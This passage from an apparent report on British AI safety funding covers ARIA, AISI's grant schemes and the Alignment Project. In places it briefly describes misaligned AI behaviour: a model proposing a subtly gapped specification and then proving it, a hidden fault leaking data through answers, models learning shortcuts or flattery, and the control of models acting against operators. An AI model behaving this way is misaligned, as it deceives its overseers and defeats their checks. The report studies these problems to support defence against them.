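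Later events support the part of this forecast about proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its general-purpose model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic published the results in October 2026, when ARIA's non-profit would have been less than a year old.

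The forecast is harder to judge for the other three tasks. A model can start proving things about a software library straight away because the library is already a precise object, but proofs about a power grid first require an accurate world model. Success with 123 libraries is therefore only weak evidence that a general-purpose model can describe a grid correctly or train a controller for it.

Cancelling the award also left a gap in the rest of the programme. The non-profit was supposed to approve the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and start maintaining their code in late 2027. In the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance of the toolkit among the problems ARIA still has to solve. The programme is due to end in December 2027, so whoever maintains the toolkit after that will need another source of money.

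### The nine applications teams

The nine applications teams already had grants, unlike the groups competing for the £18 million. Two of the nine projects had leaders at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster worked on the British power grid, which will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. They used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which devices learn by trial and error to make their own decisions while working together. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it comes with no safety guarantee. If a million car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, all learned to wait for cheap electricity at midnight, they would add 7 gigawatts of demand at once, even though waiting made sense for each charger individually. Their Oxford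 team set out to write precise safety specifications for such systems, along with test problems of increasing difficulty.

Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker studied AI that manages business processes. They planned to use PRISM, software that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes in a mathematical model. For instance, it could estimate how likely an automated accounts department is to pay the same invoice twice. Another team, led by the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

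ARIA had planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and wanted working products or real trials in them by the end of 2027. Instead, it cancelled the second stage. It let all existing projects run to their planned end dates and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA's stated reason was that it had concluded AI companies were already offering high-risk models openly. The applications teams were meant to demonstrate a safer form of release. Instead of letting customers ask a powerful model for anything, a company would keep it locked away and give them only the solutions it produced, each with a safety certificate. This would reduce the danger only if companies did not also offer high-risk models openly.

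That is a good reason to doubt that gatekeepers will control access to powerful AI, but a weak reason to abandon research on grids, because an electricity company would still benefit from a controller with a safety proof, however many chatbots were on the market. Ammann seems to accept this, since she still lists energy and supply chains as later targets and has not ruled out another applications call in 2027. A project from that call would have less than a year before the programme ends.

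### The cost to applicants

Because ARIA could change course, it avoided spending £18 million on a team that programme director Dalrymple did not expect to succeed. That sum is more than three times the original value of all 22 theory grants. Once he expected to reject every applicant, continuing would also have wasted more of their time.

The applicants still lost a good deal, because they had to design an entire organisation and persuade outside funders to promise millions of pounds, and much of that work would be useless for any other grant. Up to five teams could charge their preparation to ARIA, at an average of £200,000 each if ARIA spent the full £1 million. Any others prepared at their own expense.

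ARIA could have reduced this loss by deciding sooner. Dalrymple relied on a trend across four or five models over about a year, so some of the evidence must have been available when the second stage was due to open in June 2025. ARIA had asked applicants to predict how far general AI progress would improve their results. It could also have set itself a test, such as cancelling the award if an ordinary model could complete a given set of proofs by June. Applicants would then have known what might end the competition.

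ARIA always meant to continue in only two to four areas, so several of the nine applications teams would probably have missed the second stage even without the cancellation. But the teams that would have succeeded lost their chance, and an expert on power grids cannot easily compete for a cybersecurity grant instead.

The change did not harm universities with grants for theory or social questions, because ARIA left those contracts alone. Warwick is probably one of these universities, since its award was too large to be one of the planning grants. Some groups gained, including one at Birmingham whose grant ARIA extended by 19 months in May 2026 and increased by £886,268 to £1.5 million. This was probably Mirco Giacobbe's theory grant, since the earlier total was close to Giacobbe's original award.

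### A new director and a new aim

Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, succeeded him as director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann dropped Dalrymple's aim of persuading governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. She thinks international agreement on this is now less likely to come in time, and wants to make society more resilient instead.

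Under the original plan, proofs were meant to limit what a powerful AI system could do. Most of the new projects will instead use AI to prove things about other software, so that attackers find fewer weaknesses in it.

The new plan also depends more on AI models that ARIA does not control. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help people depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and she is unsure whether to assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. For example, a model could suggest a specification with a subtle gap and then correctly prove that the software meets it, and the proof checker would find no error.

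The thesis also renumbered the technical areas, so "TA2" means machine learning in documents from 2025 and applications in those from May 2026 onwards.

| Area | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and theory (TA1) | Languages, software, interfaces and social questions | Existing contracts continued, with a further £18m for tools |
| Machine learning (old TA2) | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled before any award |
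| Applications (TA3, now TA2) | Nine teams, then products in two to four areas | Second stage cancelled; £22m for eight cybersecurity projects |

### Why ARIA chose cybersecurity

Software partly avoids the problem of describing the real world mathematically, because engineers can read a program's code and state exactly what it must never do.

Suppose a computer at a water pumping station copies each incoming message into a 256-byte space in its memory. If the program never checks the message's length, an attacker could send 300 bytes, overwrite the next 44 bytes of memory and perhaps take control of the pump. Engineers could test thousands of messages without trying one that causes the fault. A proof can show that the program never copies more than 256 bytes, whatever the message's length, which rules out every attack of this type.

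In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues that such proofs could reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need only one way in, while defenders must block every one. It cites a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified software withstood determined attacks on vehicles, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, is now ARIA's chief executive.

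The labour required has held back formal verification. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. AI could greatly reduce this work. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Results therefore depend heavily on the choice of language and tools, which gives ARIA a reason to keep investing in its toolkit.

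ARIA's estimate of the benefits is less convincing, because a robust defence would shift some losses to other kinds of attack instead of preventing them. ARIA suggests that such a defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, because attacks cost several trillion and 30 to 40 per cent of that comes from "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a computer. That category excludes attacks that rely on stolen passwords, badly configured systems or tricks that persuade employees to help. Criminals who could no longer break into the pumping station's software might telephone an operator and ask for the password.

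### Eight-week sprints

ARIA opened the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, with a deadline six weeks later. It offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software and one "red team" to attack it. Blue teams could receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and the red team £2 million to £3 million. ARIA later announced eight projects worth £22 million. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

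Each blue team works in eight-week sprints. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team, which can watch the work throughout, then attacks the component for a week and reports what it found. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

The attacks can expose gaps in a specification. At the pumping station, the red team might record a genuine message that opens a valve and send it again the next day. The message is under 256 bytes, so the proof still holds, but the valve opens when it should not. In the next sprint, the blue team could add a rule requiring the computer to reject repeated messages. A red team that finds no gaps has not shown that none exist, especially since it has only one week and real attackers may study a valuable system for months.

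Short sprints also help ARIA avoid the problem that ended the machine-learning award. Anthropic published its proofs for 123 libraries about seven weeks after the first projects were due to start. If general-purpose models can already verify ordinary libraries, ARIA's teams can move to harder targets, such as the boundary between software and hardware, without waiting for a new grant.

This way of working will not suit every university group. ARIA expected to tell applicants its decision by 31 July and start projects on 1 September, leaving only a month to recruit staff. It wanted teams of two to four highly skilled people. The projects end in November 2027, long before a new doctoral student could finish a thesis. ARIA allows for up to £200,000 of computing per sprint on average, so a team that completed eight sprints might spend £1.6 million on computing, more than half of an average award.

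ARIA also judges teams on whether they can get their software into wide use, which favours companies and academics with industrial partners. Universities that can meet these conditions stand to receive much larger grants than before. Two average cybersecurity projects would together be worth £5.5 million, compared with £3.64 million for all 13 of the original university theory grants.

### Scaling Trust

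ARIA has also started a related programme, Scaling Trust, with a budget of nearly £50 million. It published the first version of its *Scaling Trust programme thesis* (2026) in November 2025 and opened the first call the following February. The programme is about AI agents that deal with one another on people's behalf, as when a factory's agent might buy parts from a supplier's agent. Each agent needs to verify that the other has authority to make a deal, and neither should reveal its price limit.

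Universities have a larger part in building these tools than they had in Safeguarded AI's software. ARIA lists seven tooling projects in the first group, and three have leaders at UK universities:

| University | Leader | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, with the SINE Foundation | Martin Kleppmann and Martin Pompéry | Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure |
| Cambridge | Amanda Prorok | Watermarks in robots' movements |
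| Edinburgh | Tariq Elahi | AI that reasons about the security of protocols between agents |

A watermark in this sense is a pattern that a robot adds to its movements. Other machines could use the pattern to check that the robot is running an approved control program, even if they cannot inspect the program.

ARIA is also funding two theory teams. Their subjects include "self-proving" models, which give a proof with each answer. For example, a model could output 12 as the largest number that divides both 84 and 36, along with the equation 84 − 2 × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so no larger number can work, and the user only has to check that 12 divides them both. The user can rely on this answer without trusting the model in general.

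This is close to the original idea behind Safeguarded AI, because the proof is about the AI system's own output. It also has the same limitation, since a model cannot easily prove that its advice to a patient or a minister is good.

### Money still available

Both programmes still accept proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the latest cut-off for cybersecurity blue teams, with decisions due on 30 November. More than half of a project's costs and staff time must normally be in the UK. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter, expects to fund only a few and may choose none in a given round.

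Teams that join late will have less time. Under the original timetable, a project that started in January 2027 would last 11 months at most, enough for five full sprints. ARIA planned to spend about £10 million on a joint rolling call for Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust. That would pay for up to four more cybersecurity teams, or fewer if some of the money went to Scaling Trust.

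## The AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants and Challenge Fund

The AI Security Institute's first two grant schemes paid at most £200,000 per project, less than a tenth of what an ARIA cybersecurity team can receive. They also covered subjects that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme left out, such as false news and workplace training, because applicants did not have to promise a mathematical guarantee of safety.

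AISI awarded 20 Systemic Safety Grants in 2025, 17 of them to teams led by British universities. It also opened the Challenge Fund to researchers in any country that year, but it does not seem to have published the winners' names.

### What the systemic call asked for

The government opened the Systemic Safety Grants on 15 October 2024, five months after announcing them in Seoul. Its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million of the promised £8.5 million, enough for 20 grants of £200,000, with the rest for later phases. First-phase projects would last 12 months.

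AISI expected AI to improve quickly and many more organisations to adopt it within two to five years, and wanted to know what could go wrong. In its guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, AISI invited research on the economy, national infrastructure, education, the media, law and health. A team could study an institution's vulnerabilities, collect new data or test a way to make the institution more resilient. For example, researchers might study what happens when a hospital's AI scheduling system fails on a busy day, and test whether staff could cope with a simpler backup.

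AISI also hoped to find research groups that it knew little about or had underestimated. It planned to judge the first phase mainly by whether the projects identified promising subjects for larger grants and whether the winners developed a shared understanding of the field. These goals were modest, but 20 one-year projects were unlikely to make a measurable difference to a country's safety.

The project leader had to work for a British organisation. Foreign partners could receive up to 30 per cent of the money, or £60,000 of a full grant. Universities kept the rights to their inventions but had to make every reasonable effort to publish their findings and release any software under an open-source licence.

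### How AISI chose the winners

EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the review for AISI. Applicants had six weeks to submit a proposal with a rough budget, and nobody could lead more than one. According to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to a shortlist of 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and AISI made the final choice using the panel's recommendations.

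Fewer than 7 per cent of applicants won a grant, compared with 21 per cent across UKRI in 2024–25. At most 27 per cent reached the panel, and about 24 per cent of those won a grant. If each application took one person two weeks to write, the applicants together spent about 12 years of work competing for 20 one-year projects.

With so many proposals, reviewers may have had little reason to rank the 82nd proposal above the 83rd. AISI reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random, as EPSRC's mathematics team now does for some small grants. It is unclear whether AISI used this option.

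The process also gave AISI more influence than the Haldane principle allows ministers over research council grants. AISI, which is part of a government department, made the final decisions and could consider its own objectives as well as the panel's scores. This makes sense for a body that needs particular research, but it might have put proposals that criticised government policy at greater risk of rejection.

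AISI aimed to confirm the winners about nine weeks after the November deadline, roughly half the 127 days that UKRI typically took for targeted calls in 2025–26. Shortlisted teams heard in mid-December that they had been selected and had only until 9 January to send a detailed budget. AISI's public announcement uses the institute's new name, so it must have appeared after 14 February 2025, at least two weeks later than planned.

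### The 20 projects

The table groups the winners by subject and gives the first leader named for each project. Some projects could fit more than one group.

| Subject | Organisation | Leader | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and decisions | Oxford | Adel Bibi | Testing and certifying agents that operate computers |
| Agents and decisions | Oxford | Nick Hawes | How AI should make hard choices |
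| Agents and decisions | Edinburgh | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone | Agents in competitive and cooperative games |
| Agents and decisions | King's College London | Yali Du | Cooperation between generative agents |
| Agents and decisions | Leeds | Syed Zaidi | Agents in telecoms networks |
| Misinformation | Alan Turing Institute | Alexander Babuta | Disinformation during security incidents |
| Misinformation | Oxford, with McGill and Mila in Canada | Michael Bronstein | Agents that check information |
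| Finance | Edinburgh | Alexander Serb | AI guidance on investment strategies |
| Health | Newton's Tree | Haris Shuaib | Oversight of language models in clinics |
| Law | Ulster | John Keers | AI agents in judicial decisions |
| Infrastructure and industry | Coventry | Qian Lu | Artificial data for developing self-driving vehicles |
| Infrastructure and industry | Health and Safety Executive, with Emlyn Square | Martin Thomson | AI in high-hazard workplaces |
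| Work and public services | Cambridge, with Anglia Ruskin | Brian Sheil | AI in the public sector |
| Work and public services | King's College London, with two companies | Caitlin Bentley | Skills for working with AI-controlled machines |
| Work and public services | Queen Mary, London | Gina Neff | How workers can counter AI risks |
| Privacy and data security | Imperial College London | Marios Kogias | Running AI models without exposing data |
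| Privacy and data security | Glasgow, with Edinburgh | Mark McGill | AI in wearable devices |
| Privacy and data security | Southampton, with UCL and Queensland | Shoaib Ehsan | AI that works out where a photograph was taken |
| Incidents and accountability | Nottingham | Carl Macrae | Investigating and learning from AI incidents |
| Incidents and accountability | East Anglia, with Sussex | Farhana Ferdousi Liza | Resilience and accountability in the use of AI |

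Thirteen universities led projects, and another three British universities were partners. Oxford, Edinburgh and King's took seven of the 17 university-led grants. AISI's money reached some universities that rarely appear in lists of AI safety research, such as Coventry and Ulster, but it also went to researchers whom public funders already knew well. Philip Torr, who co-led the Oxford project on computer-using agents, already held a Turing AI Fellowship.

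Finance and health each have only one project, although ministers cited both when explaining why the scheme was necessary. They also mentioned energy, which is not in any of the titles. The largest group of projects is about agents. In several of these, researchers study how agents interact, which can cause problems that testing each agent alone would miss. For example, two hotels' pricing agents might learn that both hotels earn more if neither cuts its price, even though nobody told them to collude.

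Some of the grants fund work that is closer to making AI itself safe than to systemic safety as AISI defines it. For example, Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang studied how AI systems should decide when no option is clearly best. One treatment might give a patient a longer life and another a less painful one. Chang has long argued that such options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, nor are they equal. If they were equal, adding one extra day to the longer life would make that treatment the better option, and it usually doesn't. An AI system that gives every option a single score cannot represent this, so it may choose confidently when it should ask the patient.

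### Disinformation after a crisis

The Alan Turing Institute won a grant for its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) to study how people use AI to spread false information after terrorist attacks and similar events. The Turing Institute was a partner when ministers announced the scheme in May 2024, but at the October launch the government named only EPSRC and Innovate UK as partners.

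Violent riots broke out across Britain after the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024 (Intersec, 2026), giving the country a recent reason to worry about AI spreading false information during a crisis. The early hours are especially dangerous because people want information that the authorities do not yet have. Someone could publish an AI-generated picture of an invented suspect, and a chatbot might then repeat the story to users who ask for the news.

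CETaS published its main report in February 2026, about a year after the grants were due to start. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* dates those crises to between July 2024 and December 2025. The problem now seems common, but the count doesn't show how many people believed the false material or whether any riot would have been smaller without it.

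The researchers concluded that the government's existing crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale of such campaigns. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that they proposed a separate AI crisis response strategy with clear rules for officials. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that they also wanted Ofcom to investigate. Sam Stockwell, one of the project's leaders, added that AI could help the authorities respond to a crisis as well as make it worse.

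Before the report came out, CETaS also used its research in a submission to the board that reviews Meta's decisions about content. *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025* (Stockwell, 2025) gives evidence on false AI-generated material during the Israel–Iran conflict of June 2025. A one-year grant can produce this kind of result, since the researchers needed evidence and expertise more than new technology.

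### Keeping data secret from the computer's owner

Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London worked on keeping data private when it is sent to an AI model in a commercial data centre. The data centre runs many customers' programs on the same machine, and the software that manages them can normally read all their memory. If a hospital sent patient notes to the model, an employee or a hacker who controlled that software could read the notes.

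Some processors solve this with a confidential virtual machine, a sealed part of the computer whose memory the managing software cannot read. The Imperial team used a design by the chip company Arm. The hardware records who owns each small block of memory and prevents anyone else from accessing it. Before the hospital sends the notes, it can ask for proof of what software is running in the sealed part, a process called attestation. If the proof does not match what it expected, the hospital sends nothing.

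However, an AI service often consists of several programs. One might remove the patients' names, another run the model and another check the answer. If each program has its own sealed memory, the programs have to encrypt the notes and pass them through memory that the data centre can read. In *CAEC* (2025), Sina Abdollahi and colleagues describe a way for selected virtual machines to share a protected block of memory instead. They leave a mathematical proof of the design's security to future research.

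*Sharing is caring* (2026), by Amir Al Sadi and colleagues, went further and is about building a trustworthy service from programs designed to treat each other as untrusted. Engineers usually protect secrets by minimising the code they must trust, but AI software is very large. c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference* describes the alternative of controlling which programs can communicate and letting the customer verify those controls. The hospital can then confirm that the model can send its output only to the checking program. This restriction stops a hidden fault in the model from sending the notes straight to an outsider. The fault might still hide some information in the model's answers, so the checking program has to be good at detecting it.

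The team has also released its code, which lets other engineers test and reuse the results more than a published paper alone would. But the system protects only the data, so the model could still give bad medical advice even if the hospital's notes stayed secret.

### Judging websites by their links

Bronstein, Reihaneh Rabbany and Shenyang Huang won a grant to develop AI agents that help people judge whether information is reliable. All three also co-wrote the paper on *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of website networks that researchers can use to predict how credible each site is.

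Links between sites can reveal things that the text does not. An AI system can write a convincing article for a fake local newspaper in seconds, but it is harder to persuade respected sites to link to it. If most of the links come from known hoax sites, an agent could warn the reader. This approach could misjudge honest new websites, which may also have few good links.

It is unclear whether the grant paid for CrediBench. Only four of its 12 authors worked at Oxford, and at most 30 per cent of the grant could go abroad, so other funders probably paid for much of the research even if AISI contributed. This problem is common in judging small grants, because a group with several funders may publish a good paper that none of them can fairly claim alone.

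### The second phase

AISI presented the first 20 grants as preparation for larger ones. It promised "more substantial awards" in future rounds, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a version of the call published by C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. AISI expected to use the results of the first phase to decide what those awards should support.

No second phase seems to have opened. The one-year projects should have finished by early or mid-2026, so AISI has had their results for several months. Meanwhile, it has run two other schemes, the Challenge Fund and the much larger Alignment Project.

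If there was no second phase, the scheme's grants totalled no more than £4 million, and at least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million announced in Seoul went elsewhere or remained unspent. Some of it may have gone into the £5 million Challenge Fund, which AISI opened soon after choosing the 20 projects and which also covers society's resilience to AI. The public budgets do not show whether it did.

The loss of the larger grants matters most to projects whose value grows over time. Macrae's team at Nottingham set out to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents. A year is enough to design a method and try it on a few cases, but investigators would have to use it for much longer to see patterns in what goes wrong. To continue, the team would have to compete for money from UKRI or another funder.

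### The Challenge Fund

AISI accepted applications to the Challenge Fund from 5 March to 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's public notice service. Grants could range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the £5 million total would pay for 25 to 100 projects.

Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could lead a project and receive the whole grant. British universities therefore had more competitors than in the systemic scheme, though businesses could no longer apply. There is a good argument for funding foreign institutions, since a better method of monitoring AI models would protect British users wherever it was developed, but those grants would not help keep British research groups together.

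Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists four priorities:

- safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model
- control, which means monitoring and limiting what a model can do, even if it acts against its operators' wishes
- alignment
- societal resilience, the main subject of the earlier scheme

Applicants could also propose other subjects related to safe and secure AI. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promised priority to research that would not happen without the money. AISI would have found this hard to check, because a well-funded laboratory could truthfully say that nobody had paid for a particular experiment even if it could easily have done so itself.

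AISI received over a hundred applications in the first three months and changed several terms in response to complaints. In June 2025 it began paying monthly in arrears instead of at the end of each project, which was easier for small organisations to manage. It also published guidance on which costs applicants could claim and revised its list of research priorities.

The revised timetable was also slightly shorter. AISI's *Grants* lists two to four weeks for considering an expression of interest, typically another two for the full application, and up to four for a decision. The total is eight to ten weeks, compared with the 12-week limit that UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported at the launch.

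### Who won the Challenge Fund?

The government originally promised to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks of opening the fund, which would have been by the end of May 2025. AISI was still taking applications then, and it advertised the fund again in July on Contracts Finder (2025).

AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners since. The official notices give 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contracts, which cannot be the real timetable for the research. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director listed its investment in outside research among the year's ten main achievements and reported that its programmes had attracted thousands of proposals (Beaumont, 2025). The number of proposals shows that researchers wanted the funding, but not who received it or what they found.

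It is therefore unknown what share of the money went to British universities, or whether AISI spent the full £5 million. Readers can trace most of ARIA's grants to a university using its quarterly lists. AISI could publish a similar list for the Challenge Fund with very little effort.

The success rate is also unknown. The count of "over a hundred" applications came two months before the deadline, and AISI may have made more than 25 awards, each smaller than £200,000. With exactly 100 applications and 25 awards of £200,000, the success rate would have been 25%. The table compares the two schemes where published figures allow.

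| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Total | £4m in the first phase | £5m |
| Grant per project | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Leader's location | UK | Any country |
| Businesses | Could apply | Could not apply |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 100 by June 2025 |
| Awards | 20 | Not published |
| Success rate | Under 7% | Unknown |
| Awards led by British universities | 17 | Unknown |

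### What £200,000 buys

EPSRC's New Investigator Awards provide an average of about £119,000 a year for one postdoctoral researcher and some of the lead academic's time, including a contribution to the university's overheads. At that rate, £200,000 would pay for roughly 20 months of similar work and £50,000 for roughly five.

A 12-month systemic grant could therefore pay for one full-time researcher, with perhaps £80,000 left for computing, travel, a part-time colleague or a partner organisation. Many projects had three leaders, and several involved two or three institutions. If three institutions divided a full grant equally, each would have £67,000, enough to employ one researcher for about seven months.

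In return for funding, AISI wanted the winners to study a risk that might emerge over several years, produce results that officials could act on, and meet regularly with AISI and the other teams. A university that had to advertise for a researcher might lose the first few months to recruitment. CETaS avoided this delay because it already employed its project leaders, and other established groups would have had the same advantage. The terms therefore made it harder for AISI to build up groups it did not yet know, as it hoped to do.

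The gap between what ministers wanted and what a grant could fund was wider in the Challenge Fund. Ministers asked for "robust controls" that would let people monitor AI systems and intervene when something went wrong, even if the systems were working on their own. One researcher with £200,000 could test a monitoring method on a few existing models and find out when it fails. Developing a method that a bank or a power company could rely on would take a larger team and several years. AISI has since offered grants of up to £1 million through The Alignment Project, five times the maximum in either of the earlier schemes.

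## The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the only British public scheme explicitly devoted to alignment research. AISI runs it, but foreign governments, charities and AI companies provide much of the money. In the first round, AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. It promised a second round for summer 2026 but did not hold it.

### Who pays

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and nine partners, including UKRI and ARIA, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026, six more partners had joined and its funding had risen to over £27 million.

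| Type of funder | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 | Announced contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UKRI, ARIA | | None |
| Foreign institutes | Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Australian AI Safety Institute | Canada: up to C$1m |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI: £5.6m; Amazon: up to £5m in computing credits |
| Charities and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

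The Canadian money is only for research in Canada, according to CIFAR, the research organisation that distributes it.

The launch and February announcements give no sums for AISI, UKRI or ARIA, so the British public share is uncertain. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million and Canada's contribution of about £500,000 leaves at most £21 million, and the true figure is probably much lower. If the six new partners provided the whole £12 million increase, all the British public money was in the original £15 million. Subtracting Canada's contribution from that leaves about £14.5 million, some of which Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and other early backers may have paid. British public bodies therefore probably provided about half of the fund or less. If the £15 million also included Amazon's computing credits, their share was at most a little over a third.

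Even the Alignment Project's original funding of about $20 million was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the project's grants could run for more than a year.

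### Choosing 60 projects from 800

Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. They first sent the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget. AISI received more than 800 outlines from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

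AISI's research sponsors judged these outlines and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before a separate panel assessed the full proposals. About 7 per cent of all applicants won a grant, compared with 59 per cent of those on the shortlist. AISI staff therefore made most of the rejections, whereas outside reviewers had sifted the applications for the Systemic Safety Grants.

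Staff also had to work quickly, because the timetable in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* allowed one week between the deadline and the results of the first stage. Eight hundred full-length outlines would come to almost a million words. Staff could start reading before the deadline, but they may still have had only a few minutes to assess a complicated idea from an unfamiliar field. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback.

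AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, and the government announced the awards in February 2026. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average was £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), or somewhat less in cash if the total includes computing credits.

Winners could also get commercial cloud computing and regular advice from AISI's alignment researchers. Amazon's £5 million of credits would provide about £83,000 per project if AISI divided them equally. An equal division is unlikely, because the credits may be more useful to a team training models than to one writing proofs.

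### How much went to British universities

It is unclear how much of the money British universities won. AISI's announcement of the awards linked to a full list of winners but gave no individual sums or totals by country. The three projects it described are all North American.

At least nine projects have leaders in the United States or Canada. Three are at Stanford, one is shared between Yale and MIT, and five are Canadian. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of the Canadian researchers are fellows, reports that each of the two will receive C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with the option of a second. These grants are so far below the average that multiplying the average by the number of British winners would give a poor estimate of Britain's share.

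The fund could still matter a lot to a few British groups. Ten grants of average size would be worth £4.5 million, more than the combined original value of ARIA's 13 theory grants to UK universities. But British universities had no advantage over foreign ones in this competition and could not receive some of the partners' money.

### Why AISI wanted people from other fields

AISI asked applicants to work on how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and on how to design systems that do not try to do such things. The first of these broad problems is part of control, one of the Challenge Fund's priorities, and the second is closer to alignment in the usual sense.

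The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides these problems into questions for different disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical. AISI advised researchers to go straight to the questions in their own field. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists cognitive science, interpretability and guarantees for reinforcement learning among the subjects. The agenda also includes questions for economists and for specialists in computational complexity, the study of which problems computers can solve with limited time and memory.

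Complexity theorists have spent decades studying how a weak checker can rely on the answers of a much more powerful system, a question that is central to alignment. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the fund's advisers, helped to invent interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the powerful system questions that it can answer consistently only if its claim is true.

Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind person that one of two otherwise identical balls is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and then asks the friend whether they have been swapped. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be almost certain that the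 colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

People who supervise a very capable AI system may be in a similar position. No one has found an equally simple test for whether the system has been honest when it writes a long piece of legal advice or a large computer program, so AISI wanted theorists to work on the problem.

Economists design rules for people who may have private information and reasons to lie. Cognitive scientists study how people form goals and judgements, which could help AI developers decide what to learn from human feedback. For instance, a model may learn to flatter if it is trained on the choices of users who prefer flattering answers to accurate ones.

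There is also a practical argument for variety. OpenAI, which spends heavily on its own alignment research, says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of theoretical work, and that outside research will be especially valuable if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. A company has less reason to investigate ideas that would be useful only if its current approach failed.

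AISI welcomed people who were just beginning to explore the field, but it also judged teams on their track record and would not pay for training. An experienced economist with a new idea about AI could meet these terms much more easily than a junior researcher who wanted to change fields.

### A training method with known odds

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its errors are small. Researchers often compare this to a ball rolling across a landscape in which height represents error. With standard methods, the ball loses energy and stops in whichever valley it reaches. Two valleys may be equally deep, so the models they represent pass the same tests, even if one has learned the goal its developers intended and the other has learned a shortcut.

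Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. In this method the ball never loses energy, so it keeps moving. It travels slowly over low ground and so spends most of its time there.

Suppose the ball crosses any valley floor at 0.1 metres per second. Valley A is 2 metres wide and valley B is 1 metre wide, so each crossing takes 20 seconds in A and 10 seconds in B. If the ball crosses both equally often, an engineer who stops it on a valley floor at a random moment has a two-thirds chance of finding it in A, wherever it started. With standard training, odds like these are hard to calculate in advance.

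The Stanford researchers want to find out whether they can use this predictability to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. They will also test whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, makes the method faster.

The calculation holds only if the ball has time to explore the landscape. That is easy with two valleys but may be impossible with billions of dimensions. Even if the method works, someone still has to find out which valleys contain the aligned models.

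### Making an AI system forget

Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and information to AI. One of their subjects is "memory design". A developer can erase an AI system's memory of an inspection, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

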